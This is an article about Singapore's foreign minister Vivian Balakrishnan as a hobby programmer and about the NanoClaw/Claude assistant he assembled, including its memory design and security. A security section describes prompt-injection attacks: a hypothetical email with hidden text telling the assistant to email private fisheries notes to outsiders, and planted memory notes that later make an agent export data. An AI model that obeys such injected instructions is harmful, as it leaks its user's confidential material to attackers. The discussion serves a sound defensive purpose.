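# Vivian Balakrishnan as a programmer and builder of AI tools, and his case for technically literate policymakers

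## From a first home computer to minister for the Smart Nation, 1982 to 2025

Vivian Balakrishnan is a Singaporean politician and former eye surgeon who has been his country's foreign minister since October 2015. He has written programs and built electronics as a hobby since the early 1980s. The hobby drew press attention in 2026. That April, he published the design of an AI assistant he had assembled for his own diplomatic work. On 16 May, he presented it to a conference of engineers and argued that people in authority must use AI themselves if they are to govern it. Lim covered the talk for the South China Morning Post in *Singapore minister reveals why human touch still important in AI era*.

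The assistant depends on a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to written input with text. It is also an AI agent, a program that uses an LLM to take actions, such as reading files or sending messages, as well as to answer.

Balakrishnan won a President's Scholarship in 1980, studied medicine at the National University of Singapore and became a Fellow of the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh in 1991. According to his official biography, *Dr Vivian BALAKRISHNAN*, from Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, he became medical director of the Singapore National Eye Centre in 1999 and chief executive of Singapore General Hospital a year later. He entered parliament in 2001 and was environment minister from 2011 to 2015. From 2014 to 2021 he ran the Smart Nation programme, the government's effort to bring digital technology into public services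 and daily life. For roughly six of those years, he was also foreign minister.

### The Apple II Plus and the gadget boxes

In 1982 Singapore's civil service began lending its staff money to buy computers. Balakrishnan's father, a lecturer, borrowed far more than a month's salary to buy an Apple II Plus. Balakrishnan (2014), in *Singapore Maker Festival Launch 2014*, recalled that the 6,000 Singapore dollars bought 48 kilobytes of memory, a green-screen monitor, one 140-kilobyte floppy disk drive and an Epson dot-matrix printer.

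Most of the detail about what he did with it, and about the next thirty years of tinkering, comes from one newspaper profile, *What's in Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's gadget boxes* by Cheong (2014), which The Straits Times ran on 23 April 2014. It rests largely on his own account. He told Cheong that he was not very good at computer games and learned to program in order to hack them. One of his first targets was Odyssey, a text-based role-playing game in which players moved their characters with the keyboard. He found the keys a nuisance and wanted a joystick, so he reprogrammed the controls to accept one. A change like that means finding the part of the program that waits for a key press and making it respond to the joystick as well. There was no internet to ask, and he worked from library books. (Cheong has him doing this "as a boy", but he was about 21 and a medical student when the Apple arrived.)

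He also took the machine apart and added hardware so that it could run WordStar, a word processor. He was astonished that he could cut and paste.

As an ophthalmologist in the 1990s, Balakrishnan wrote programs to simplify the recording of eye tests. They are his only early programs with a professional use. Cheong gives them a single sentence, so it is hard to judge how elaborate they were or whether colleagues used them too.

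The gate controller is better documented, because he showed it to the newspaper. He built it over several late nights from microcontroller boards and relays. A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip that reads signals and switches things on and off. A relay is a switch that lets the microcontroller's weak current control a much stronger one, such as the supply to a motor. The device connected wirelessly to his phone, and he or a family member could open the gate by entering the correct passcode in a web-based app. He called it "one of the few usable things I have made", and said his job left hardly any time to finish a product.

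The rest of the collection, which he kept in square boxes, was mostly kits: a pocket calculator he had soldered together in a few days, a Lego Mindstorms tank, and a set of motors, dimmers and sensors that snap together with magnets.

He described himself to Cheong as a "serious hobbyist", which seems about right. The profile shows that he understood how other people's machines worked and could modify them, but seldom finished a design of his own.

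In 2014, Balakrishnan already thought primary school children could, with some guidance, learn to program a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card that cost about $38. If he could learn, he said, many others probably could. That January, he had brought enthusiasts to an awards ceremony in his constituency to teach children and parents to make simple robots.

### The Maker Festival argument

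On 24 November 2014 the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, announced a Smart Nation Programme Office, headed by Balakrishnan, to coordinate the use of information technology across government agencies (Tan, *Singapore sets up smart nation programme office*, 2014). Eleven days later Balakrishnan opened the Singapore Maker Festival, a gathering of people who build their own devices. The organisers had invited him before anyone knew of his appointment. In his speech he explained why he thought the time had come for makers.

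He began with economic history. Before the industrial revolution, craftsmen designed and made things by hand and sold them to the few people nearby. Factories then made cheap, standard goods for a mass market, but turned most workers into operators who repeated one task all day. Singapore prospered from factory production by inviting multinational companies to manufacture there, and it became the world's largest maker of hard disks. But hard disks became a commodity, and a country that still made them in 2014 could not pay the wages of twenty years before, so Singapore needed another source of income.

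Balakrishnan named customisation first among the changes that might supply one. Hardware had also become very cheap. He compared the $6,000 Apple of 1982 with a Xiaomi smartphone that cost $169 without a contract, and less in Shenzhen, the Chinese electronics hub. The speaker before him, Mitch Altman, was known for the TV-B-Gone, a gadget that switches off televisions. Balakrishnan put the cost of its parts at two dollars, falling to one dollar the next year.

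Sensors and connections were getting cheaper too. He argued that the price of devices that measure heat, air quality or the water in a drain was falling towards zero. A standard microcontroller chip cost about two US dollars, and he had just bought a WiFi module for about five that could plug into an Arduino, a circuit board popular with electronics hobbyists. Once everybody owns a transmitter and receiver, devices can also form a mesh network, in which they pass messages along for their neighbours without needing a central company to carry them.

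On the demand side, he saw mass production giving way to "mass customisation". He asked whether any two people in the room had the same home screen on their phones, and pointed to the trouble people take to make their blue jeans unlike anyone else's. This demand creates work for people who can adapt a product for a small group. With parts that cost almost nothing and connections that need no central provider, a person at home can design, build and share things that once took a factory. He concluded that the limiting factor was no longer money but imagination. The government would help by releasing data and by acting as a first customer whose approval a maker could show to others.

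The prices are more persuasive than the conclusion. Phones with unique home screens and most blue jeans still come from enormous factories, and their owners only rearrange the icons or bleach the denim. The two-dollar chip is cheap because of mass production. The cost of parts had collapsed for people who already knew how to use them, but skill and time were as scarce as before. Balakrishnan had complained to Cheong about the shortage of time eight months earlier. Software that writes software, which he took up in 2026, is much more directly relevant to that shortage than a cheap chip is.

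To build skill in the long run, he wanted all students to learn some basics of programming or computational thinking, starting in primary school, as he told Channel NewsAsia in an interview (Kwang, 2015, *Smart Nation an opportunity to ‘shift tone of society’*). He hoped citizens would then use public data to solve problems instead of waiting for the government. In an example from his own ministry, more than 200 sensors in Singapore's drains automatically triggered tweets about water levels and the likelihood of floods, under a hashtag that cynics had once used to complain about flooding.

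### "A hacker and a dabbler"

The best-known description of the hobby comes from Lee (2015), *Transcript of Speech by Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong at Founders Forum*, given at a reception for technology entrepreneurs on 20 April 2015. Lee called Balakrishnan "both a hacker and a dabbler", an eye surgeon who no longer got to operate and so built simple robots, assembled watches and wireless devices, and programmed apps. Balakrishnan made much the same joke about himself in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026).

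Lee added that the apps, which he did not name, ran on live data from Balakrishnan's own ministry, and joked that this was called user-testing. The apps fetched the data through APIs, the interfaces by which one program requests information from another. Later in the speech, Lee admitted that the government's APIs were not as polished or standardised as they should be, and that some data came only as a plain text file that programmers had to process for themselves. A minister who writes an app using his own ministry's data runs into such problems directly.

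Lee could program too. He had taken a mathematics degree at Cambridge and then a diploma in computer science (Digital Journal, *Singapore Prime Minister publishes his code for his Sudoku solver*). He told the entrepreneurs that the last program he had written, several years earlier, was a Sudoku solver in C++. On 4 May he released the source code on Facebook. Tan (2015) reported the release for the Singapore news site Mothership in *PM Lee Hsien Loong reveals he is secretly a coding nerd*.

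Balakrishnan translated the solver from C++ into JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, and remarked on the difference between static and dynamic typing. A type is the kind of value that a name in a program stands for, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In C++ the types are static. The programmer fixes the type of each name in advance, and the compiler, which turns the code into something the machine can run, checks them all before the program starts. It therefore rejects the second of these lines, because `cell` must hold a whole number:

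```
int cell = 5;
cell = "five";
```

JavaScript has dynamic typing, which means that the type belongs to the value, and a variable can hold values of different types. With `let` in place of `int`, both lines run, and `cell` holds first a number and then a word. This makes code shorter and quicker to change, but some mistakes appear only when the program runs. For instance, a digit that a player types into a web page arrives as text, and if the programmer forgets to convert it to a number, JavaScript evaluates `"5" + 1` as `"51"`.

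The translation is a modest programming exercise, since Lee had already worked out how to search for the solution. But it requires reading another person's code closely enough to reproduce what it does, which is better evidence of programming ability than assembling a calculator from a kit.

### Open data, and the years to 2025

Later in 2015, Balakrishnan presented a trial version of data.gov.sg, the government's open-data site, at GeekCamp, a programmers' event at the National University of Singapore. His co-presenter was Li Hongyi, the prime minister's son and a former Google product manager then working for the state's technology agency. Mothership drew attention to Balakrishnan's black T-shirt, which read "If at first you don't succeed, call it version 0.01".

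The site tested his hope that citizens would build things from public data. According to OpenGov Asia, it opened as a public trial in July 2015 and added a page for developers, with frequently updated environment and transport data, in April 2016. By the last quarter of that year it had about 990 datasets, some 200,000 page views a month and between 2,000 and 3,000 downloads. Roughly one download for every hundred page views suggests that many more people looked at the data than built something with it, though the download count may miss apps that fetch data through an API.

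Balakrishnan kept to the theme after he moved to the foreign ministry. In *Innovative Solutions for a Smart City Conference at World Cities Summit 2016*, Balakrishnan (2016) asked his audience to remember five things: openness to experimentation, open standards, open source, open data and an open society. At a technology festival he repeated his argument about mass customisation, using 3D printers as the example. GovInsider's *Balakrishnan: ‘Be the solution'* reports his suggestion that ships might one day carry raw materials for home printing instead of finished goods. That would matter to Singapore, which has one of the world's largest container ports.

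His official work on technology, meanwhile, was national in scale. The Prime Minister's Office credits him with leading the national digital identity system, digital payments, the first moves to develop government software in-house, a national AI strategy and the contact-tracing system TraceTogether. The privacy assurances given for TraceTogether later caused him political trouble.

In September 2023, nearly ten months after the release of ChatGPT, he spoke about AI at the United Nations in New York, at an event Singapore had convened with six other countries, including the United States and Kenya (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks at the 78th UNGA*, 2023). He drew an example from his old profession, the use of AI to predict eye diseases from images of the retina. Mothership (2023) reported his warning that it was not enough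 for Singapore to "just get on the bandwagon and do it". He was speaking as a minister about national policy, and the record of his own building resumes only in 2026. By his account, his personal agent first ran around the middle of February that year.

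## The assistant he assembled in early 2026

In May 2026 Balakrishnan was visiting 12 countries and meeting hundreds of people. He needed to know each country's economy, geography and history, and to know the people he met as individuals, "not just something from a brief", as he told the engineers that month. He wanted to look up any fact from wherever he was, and to dig further when he needed to. LLMs could already draft and analyse for him, but they had no memory of his speeches or the articles he had collected. Most of the design he published in April is about giving them that memory.

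### Why NanoClaw

The best-known program for building such an assistant was OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released in November 2025. It had broad access to a user's messages, files and online accounts, and Balakrishnan ruled it out for security reasons. Someone then pointed him to NanoClaw, a much smaller open-source program with the same purpose. Its author, the software engineer Gavriel Cohen, had released it on 31 January 2026, according to VentureBeat. Balakrishnan had his agent running about two weeks later.

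He considered it vital that NanoClaw's code was short enough for him to read and "sort of understand", and that it runs each agent in a container, a sealed-off environment where a program can access only the files and connections it has been given. He explained the appeal of containers as a surgeon would, saying that no operation is routine, that things will break, and that you want them to break within barriers.

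Estimates of NanoClaw's length differ. VentureBeat put the core logic at roughly 500 lines, which a person could check in about eight minutes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the core engine at about 4,000 lines, in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*. In early 2026 the NanoClaw project gave the size of its code as 34,900 tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads. At around ten tokens a line, that is about 3,500 lines, much closer to Karpathy's figure. A patient amateur could read 4,000 lines properly in a few evenings, though not in eight minutes. OpenClaw, by comparison, had about 400,000 lines.

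The agent that ran in February must have been much simpler than the one he later published, because several of the later version's parts did not exist yet. The public repository for mnemon, the program that stores the agent's memory, opened only on 20 February, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. NanoClaw's *Releases* (2026) dates a ready-made add-on for transcribing speech to 4 March and one for building a wiki to 5 April. Balakrishnan had posted his design on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, by 25 April, the date of the first comments on it.

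### From documents to facts to pages

Balakrishnan's *NanoClaw* design document starts from the fact that an LLM keeps nothing from one session to the next. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program cuts the user's documents into chunks, finds the chunks that most resemble the question, and pastes them into the prompt. Balakrishnan objects that this supplies raw text, so the LLM has to work out what the passages mean together every time somebody asks a question.

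His system has three layers. The first is an archive of speech transcripts and saved articles, which nothing alters after they go in.

The second layer is a knowledge graph, a store of separate facts with links between them. Claude reads each document and extracts facts, insights and style preferences, each worded to make sense on its own. Mnemon saves every entry with a category, an importance score, tags, a date and its links to other entries. Links can record order in time, a shared person or thing, cause and effect, or similarity of meaning. Mnemon contains no LLM, so Claude chooses what to save and which entries belong together, while Mnemon stores and searches them, catches duplicates, and gradually lowers the importance of old entries. The project's sample graph has 87 entries and 2,150 links.

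There is one shared store, plus a separate one for each chat group. An agent working in one group cannot read another group's memory.

For the third layer, Claude compiles the facts into timelines and into wiki pages about people, organisations and concepts. The idea comes from *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026), a note published on 4 April. In Karpathy's version, an LLM reads each new source once, updates every page the source affects, perhaps 10 to 15, and marks where the new material contradicts the old. The user chooses the sources and asks questions, and the LLM does the bookkeeping that makes people abandon wikis.

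Karpathy's LLM writes its pages directly from the sources. He finds that with about a hundred sources, it can locate the right page from a plain index, with no special search system. Balakrishnan put the graph between the sources and the pages, so that the assistant searches the facts while he reads the pages on his Apple devices in Obsidian, a note-taking app.

An invented example shows the difference from RAG. Suppose that in a 2023 speech Balakrishnan mentioned a foreign minister's promise of a direct air route, and that a 2025 article reported that the airline had decided to drop it after six months. He now asks about the state of air links with that country. RAG has to find both passages, and the one in the speech may say only "my friend has promised me the route", which names neither the friend nor the country. In Balakrishnan's design, Claude would have filled in the names and dates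 when the documents arrived, and mnemon would hold two linked facts. A timeline page might already list both events in order.

Balakrishnan's assistant differs from RAG less than he suggests. Like RAG, it searches for text that resembles the question and pastes it into the prompt, but it searches short, prepared statements instead of raw chunks. When he writes that the agent "gets smarter over time", this is because the store improves, not because Claude learns from his documents.

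Preparing the statements also risks losing nuance, because each one is Claude's paraphrase and diplomats choose their words with care. If Claude drops an "in principle" while extracting a fact, the assistant will keep recalling the wrong version, and the wiki will repeat it. A commenter under Karpathy's note, lidorshimoni, raised a similar worry, that an LLM's inventions could slowly become the "ground truth" as it rewrites its pages. Balakrishnan can go back to the original files and correct a wiki page when he spots a mistake, but his design doesn't include the periodic check Karpathy recommends, in which the LLM reviews the whole wiki for contradictions and outdated claims.

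### How the assistant finds a fact

Balakrishnan did not want to depend on keywords, because a search for "fisheries" would miss an entry about "the trawler fleet". His assistant therefore also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small model, nomic-embed-text, produces them. It takes up 274 megabytes and runs on the Raspberry Pi through Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer.

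The standard way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so that only their direction counts. A result near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they are mostly unrelated.

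Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Say the question "Who looks after fisheries there?" has the embedding (2, 1, 0). An entry about the minister in charge of the trawler fleet has (4, 2, 1), and an entry about the airport has (0, 1, 3). For the trawler entry the formula gives

$$\frac{2\cdot4+1\cdot2+0\cdot1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{21}}\approx0.98$$

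It gives the airport entry 1/(√5 × √10), or about 0.14. The trawler entry scores much higher, although it shares no important word with the question.

Mnemon can also follow links from one fact to others, which gives it a second list of candidates. It merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each entry 1/(*k* + its rank) for every list it appears in and sorts the entries by total score, highest first. The constant *k* is often 60. With *k* at 60, an entry that ranks third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032, while an entry that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016.

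In Balakrishnan's design, this search runs automatically before every answer, and Claude receives the results along with the question. The standard Mnemon setup only reminds the agent that it has a memory and lets it decide whether to search. Automatic recall makes sense for a briefing tool because an LLM may not detect that it is missing something. The drawback is that Claude sometimes has to process irrelevant facts, and Balakrishnan has to pay for that.

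### One spoken question, from phone to reply

Suppose Balakrishnan is in a car and asks the assistant by voice what he last said about a country's port.

1. He records a voice note in WhatsApp. Baileys, a program on the Pi, receives it by imitating the connection that WhatsApp's own desktop app uses. Cohen described this to Software Engineering Daily as a "non-sanctioned" community connection, and Balakrishnan suspects that it is not quite what WhatsApp or its owner, Meta, would like.
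2. Whisper.cpp, a speech-recognition program, turns the recording into text on the Pi.
3. NanoClaw keeps incoming messages in a small database and checks it continually. When it finds the new one, it starts the container for that chat, unless the container is already running.
4. Ollama computes the embedding of the question. Mnemon finds the closest facts and those linked to them, and the assistant adds them to the prompt.
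5. Inside the container, Anthropic's software kit for building agents sends the prompt to Claude over the internet, while a separate program supplies the access key on the way out. Claude may answer at once, or it may first request an action, such as opening a wiki page or searching the web. The kit then performs the action and sends Claude the result, and the two go back and forth until Claude has an answer.
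6. NanoClaw collects the answer, and Baileys delivers it to the chat. After a period without messages, the container shuts down.

Balakrishnan's assistant runs NanoClaw, the containers, the transcription and the embeddings on a Raspberry Pi 5 with eight gigabytes of RAM, which also holds the stored memory. Claude, which writes every answer, runs on Anthropic's servers, so his statement that the assistant "runs entirely on a Raspberry Pi" is true only of the other components. Anthropic therefore receives the text of each question, the facts that mnemon recalls for that question, and any images he sends.

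He also writes that because the embedding model is local, no document content leaves his network. This is true of the embedding step, but Claude is the only LLM among the active parts, so articles have to be sent to Anthropic for Claude to extract facts from them. The wiki pages also leave his network, because a Mac Mini copies them from the Pi to Apple's iCloud, which syncs them to his phone.

### Checking before waking Claude

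The assistant also works on a schedule, for example to prepare regular briefings. Balakrishnan pays for the text that Claude reads and writes each time the agent wakes, which adds up for frequent jobs. To reduce this cost, NanoClaw's developers added a feature on 25 March that first runs a short conventional script and wakes the agent only if the script finds something new.

In an invented example, a job checks every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, for an email he is waiting for. Six of those checks find something relevant, and waking Claude costs five cents. Waking it for every check would cost 144 × $0.05 = $7.20 a day, and the script cuts that to 6 × $0.05 = $0.30. The cost with the script is the original cost multiplied by the share of checks that find something. That share is 100% for a briefing he wants every morning, so the script saves nothing there.

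### Who built what

Balakrishnan told his audience in May that he had not written Claude, Baileys, mnemon, whisper.cpp or the program that handles his access keys. He said his own work was "just tool assembly" and did not even count as "vibe-coding", which means describing what you want to an LLM and using the code it produces.

Some reports credited him with more than he had done. Noqta's *Singapore's Foreign Minister Open-Sources His Personal AI Second Brain* (2026) said he had published NanoClaw and the full code of the assistant. NanoClaw is Cohen's project, and Balakrishnan posted only a description of his installation, with no program code. The mistake is understandable, because he titled the document "NanoClaw — Personal Claude Assistant", used that name for the whole system and linked to Cohen's project only in the last line. He also listed mnemon as a "custom" tool, though in May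 he said he had never met its developer.

On the other hand, "tool assembly" probably understates the work a little. NanoClaw had no settings files, so a user who wanted it to behave differently told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which rewrote the program. Balakrishnan said he relied on an LLM for this tailoring. His installation includes a web portal, a script that watches for new articles, and the copying arrangement with the Mac Mini. These would have needed code to connect them to the rest, and Claude most likely wrote it on his instructions. That is fairly close to vibe-coding, except that he says he looks through the code before he approves it, and that "it does help if you understand coding".

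His own contribution was to choose the parts, decide how they should fit together, and select the material that went into the memory. Choosing the parts took some judgement, since the programs he combined were only weeks old and he adopted Karpathy's wiki idea within three weeks of its publication.

### The move to version 2

Tailoring also made the assistant hard to update. On 22 April, three days before the first comments on his design, Cohen's project released version 2 of NanoClaw, a complete rewrite. Roughly 44 small releases followed in about two weeks, and a migration script for existing users arrived only on 8 May. The script copies settings, scheduled jobs and each group's files, but it cannot carry over a user's changes to the old source code. The NanoClaw migration guide recommends keeping those changes for reference, because the new architecture is too different for them to work.

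Balakrishnan found the move to version 2 "not at all smooth". He left version 1 running on the Pi and installed version 2 on another computer. In mid-May, version 1 was still the agent he used most. Cohen acknowledged to Software Engineering Daily that users with customised copies had been frustrated, and that the project had not explained well enough how to make changes that would survive an update.

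Version 2 also weakens one of Balakrishnan's reasons for choosing NanoClaw. By the project's later count, the program has grown to about 29,300 lines, and the time needed to understand it has gone from eight minutes to "an afternoon". OpenClaw is still about fifteen times as long, at 434,453 lines, but NanoClaw is now a lot of code for a foreign minister to read in his spare time.

### How useful it is

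When Balakrishnan announced the assistant in April, he said it answered his questions, researched topics, sent daily updates, drafted speeches and condensed information. He called it invaluable and added, "I don't dare switch it off!", according to Gupta (2026), in *Singapore minister builds AI 'second brain' for diplomat*. Three weeks later he told the engineers that it had been "incredibly useful" for travelling and meeting people, and that Claude had generated the first version of his presentation to them.

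Keeping two versions of the program running on separate computers is good evidence that he uses it, since few people would do so for show, but it is much weaker evidence that the assistant is accurate. He has not published figures for how often it recalls facts correctly or how much time it saves him after he has checked its work. He has also not compared it with plain RAG, or with Claude given the same documents without the graph, so there is no way to tell how much the elaborate memory adds.

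## Is the assistant safe for a foreign minister to use?

Balakrishnan's design is good at keeping the assistant away from his passwords and from the rest of the computer it runs on, but it does much less to stop an outsider from tricking the assistant with an email. The harm this could do depends largely on what he keeps in the assistant's memory, and he has described the contents in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

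### What the design prevents

Each chat group has its own container, so an agent that goes wrong in one group cannot read another group's messages or damage its files. It can read the shared memory, but only the main group's agent, which has extra privileges, can change it.

An agent sends a message by putting a file in its group's folder. NanoClaw identifies the sender by the folder and ignores anything in the message about its origin. If somebody gets the agent in a travel-planning group to pose as the main agent, its file is still in the travel group's folder, so it can write only to that group's chat.

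Agents also need secret keys to use online services such as Claude. If a key were inside the container, an attacker who took over the agent could copy it and use it from anywhere. OneCLI prevents this by keeping the key outside the container and adding it to each request on its way out. OneCLI's co-founder, who is not a neutral judge, praised this part of the write-up in a comment under the document. An attacker could still use the key through a hijacked agent, because OneCLI would add it to that agent's requests too.

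Two lists limit access further. One is optional and sets who can give the agent work in a particular chat. In its stricter mode, NanoClaw discards messages from everyone else. In its looser mode, a message from someone not on the list cannot start the agent, but NanoClaw stores it as background, so Claude may well read it the next time a permitted person writes.

The other list sets which folders on the Raspberry Pi a container may open and blocks the places where keys and passwords are usually stored. The agents cannot read this list. NanoClaw also accepts only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores in the names of group folders. Without that check, a name containing `../` could lead outside the group's folder to the rest of the disk.

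Finally, because the Pi does its own transcription and embedding, no speech-recognition or embedding service receives the minister's recordings or documents.

### An email that gives orders

On 26 April a commenter called danbri asked Balakrishnan whether he was comfortable with the protection against prompt injection, in which an LLM treats outside text as an instruction. Danbri warned that a simple message can make an AI linked to WhatsApp leak a lot of information, and that checking the characters in a folder name doesn't help if an LLM with access to tools then reads the name as trusted text.

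Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its owner's request, the facts from its memory, and the email it has to summarise all as text. Developers train models to follow the owner and treat the rest as information, but models still sometimes get this wrong. Email makes the problem worse because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. Balakrishnan lists Gmail among the assistant's active channels, with permission to read and send.

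In a hypothetical attack, someone emails Balakrishnan an invitation to a conference. The email ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to find the minister's notes on fisheries talks and send them to the organisers. Balakrishnan then asks Claude to summarise his morning's mail. If Claude follows the hidden instruction, it searches the memory and emails the notes. The container doesn't prevent this, even when it works as intended, because Claude has permission both to search the memory and to send email.

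The attack works only if the assistant reads mail from strangers, has access to private notes and can send those notes out, so removing any one of these would stop it. For example, the assistant could hold every outgoing email until Balakrishnan approved it. In his May talk, Balakrishnan said that NanoClaw requires him to approve "dash access" for the agent ("dash" is probably a mistranscription of Bash, a program that runs typed commands). He did not mention an approval step for email in the talk or in the design document.

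An injected instruction can also take effect long after an attacker plants it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency that oversees the digital industry, gives an example in its *Case Study* (2026) on the safe use of OpenClaw. An attacker plants one note instructing the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and another instructing it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks harmless on its own, but when the agent writes a financial report months later, it recalls both and sends the data to the outside backup.

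Balakrishnan's assistant could be vulnerable to planted instructions because its automatic recall presents stored entries to Claude as a "system reminder". If Claude had saved such an instruction as a fact, it would later look like part of the assistant's own setup. Balakrishnan picks the articles that go into the memory himself, which makes the attack harder, but he wouldn't see an instruction written in white text on a white background.

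### What is in the memory

Another commenter, clementstrange, asked whether Claude had access to mnemon and, if so, how Balakrishnan made sure that it did not read everything there.

He can't ensure that, because Claude wrote the entries. The container also includes a copy of mnemon, so Claude can run more searches. For any one question, Anthropic's servers probably receive only a small part of the memory, but over time they have received nearly all of it, despite the document's assurance that no content leaves the network.

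By 26 May Balakrishnan had not replied to either commenter on the page. In his talk on 16 May, though, he said that a hacker would get at most his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy "which I have curated anyway". He also said that one way to deal with security is to put only already published material into the assistant.

If this describes his assistant accurately, it answers clementstrange well and danbri decently. It hardly matters if Anthropic, or a thief, reads speeches already on the ministry's website. But in April he had said he computed the embeddings at home because the memory "contains personal and policy-sensitive content". He said he transcribed voice notes locally because they "contain private conversations". He also listed conversations, alongside speeches and articles, as material Claude extracts facts from.

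He may have removed the sensitive material before the talk, or used "policy-sensitive" loosely for his own notes on public documents. He has not explained the difference between the two accounts. The April description deserves at least as much weight as a quick aside on stage, because it is more detailed and gives the reason for a design choice.

Even if the assistant's memory held only published speeches, his questions would still need protection. If he asked about one country's position on a shipping lane four times in a week, a foreign intelligence service could learn something from those questions that it could not learn from the speeches.

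His reply also covers only theft, but an attacker who controlled the assistant could send messages as well as read them. A false message from a foreign minister might do more damage than a leaked summary. The risk is smaller if the assistant has its own Gmail and WhatsApp accounts, but he has not said whose accounts it uses. The WhatsApp link is also unofficial, as he admits, so Meta could block the account or break the connection without warning.

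### The advice from Singapore's own agencies

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May, two days before Balakrishnan's talk, supports his decision to avoid OpenClaw. By mid-February researchers had found 824 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace, and by late April they had catalogued more than 400 vulnerabilities related to the program, over ten of them critical. But IMDA wrote that many of the same precautions apply to OpenClaw's alternatives.

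On 28 May Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) followed with a shorter notice, *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). It mentions NanoClaw once, as a newer variant that organisations should evaluate against their own security requirements before using, but neither endorses it nor warns of a known flaw in it.

CSA advises individuals and organisations separately, and its advice for organisations is stricter. Balakrishnan falls between the two because he built the assistant as a hobby but uses it for official work. The table compares his published setup with both agencies' main recommendations.

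| Recommendation | Balakrishnan's setup | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on a separate device | A Raspberry Pi, with a Mac Mini to copy files | Yes |
| Keep keys out of the agent's reach | OneCLI adds them outside the container | Yes, though he does not mention replacing them regularly |
| Restrict access to files | A list of permitted folders | Yes |
| Use several narrow agents instead of one powerful one | One agent per chat group, but the main group has extra privileges | Partly |
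| Do not rely on containers alone, since programs can escape from them | Containers, permitted folders and OneCLI | Partly |
| Restrict who can instruct the agent | An optional list of senders for each chat | Partly; he does not mention a list for email |
| Limit which outside services the agent can contact | OneCLI handles outgoing web traffic, but he describes no such limit | Unclear |
| Give the agent its own accounts | He does not specify whose accounts it uses | Unclear |
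| Keep sensitive data away from the agent | "Policy-sensitive" in April, already published in May | Unclear |
| Require human approval for high-stakes actions | He approves "dash access", but mentions no approval for email | Unclear |
| Log the agent's actions and test its defences with deliberate attacks | He mentions neither an action log nor such tests | Unclear |
| Install updates promptly | In mid-May he still relied on version 1, over three weeks after version 2 came out | Doubtful |

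Balakrishnan does best on the points that NanoClaw and OneCLI handle for him. The unclear points mostly depend on his own choices, and he could clarify several of them by adding a few lines to the document.

The agencies returned to the subject in November, after Meta launched an agent called Muse in Singapore. Lee (2026) reported their joint advice in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, an article for The Straits Times. The agencies advised users to try an agent on a secondary email account first, and to check with their employer before connecting a work account. They said the agent should ask before it sends a message, and users should approve each request separately instead of choosing "always allow". They also advised users to set these limits in the apps' settings, because an agent may not consistently follow instructions given in a chat.

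The agencies advised that the best protection against hidden instructions is "to limit what your agent can see or do". Balakrishnan's argument in May was about what the agent can see, but an assistant that can send email also needs limits on what it can do.

### The rules on government information

Singapore's Prime Minister's Office (2023) told parliament in *Communications on Official Matters on Personal Mobile Devices* that political officeholders, including ministers, and civil servants may discuss work on their own phones. But they may not share classified information that way or open government email on a personal device. The assistant's link to Gmail does not in itself break the email rule, because Gmail is not a government service.

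In January 2024, the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) set out rules for LLMs that depend on how sensitive the data is. The government keeps its most sensitive data off the internet altogether. Agencies may use open-source models for sensitive data, but only on government computers. They may use commercial models for less sensitive data, under contracts that cover matters such as whether the company can keep the data or train on it (MCI, 2024). The ministry, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), confirmed in July 2026 that this approach still applied (MDDI, 2026).

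MDDI has also told parliament that public officers may not enter sensitive or classified information into AI systems the government has not approved. An approved alternative is Pair Chat, the government's own chatbot, which about 80% of the 150,000 officers had used by November 2025 (MDDI, 2025).

There is no evidence that Balakrishnan put classified information into his assistant, and if everything in it is already public, his use of it does not break these rules. But "policy-sensitive" material could be too sensitive for an unapproved system even if it is not classified, and nobody has said publicly whether the government approved his. The government's contracts would not normally cover a personal account with Anthropic. The replies about AI refer to "public officers", while the 2023 reply on phones names officeholders separately. The AI rules may therefore not bind a minister in the same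 way, though it would be odd if they were less strict for him than for his staff.

### Dependence on an American company

The assistant stops working if Balakrishnan loses access to Claude. In his May talk, he predicted that national security and rivalry between the superpowers would affect the availability of AI, and four weeks later they did.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards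 and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). At first, Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations.

Nothing suggests that the order affected Balakrishnan. His assistant had been running since February, so it did not need either model, and the older models stayed available throughout. But the order showed how quickly access can disappear. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted the continuing risk of the US government turning Anthropic's models off again.

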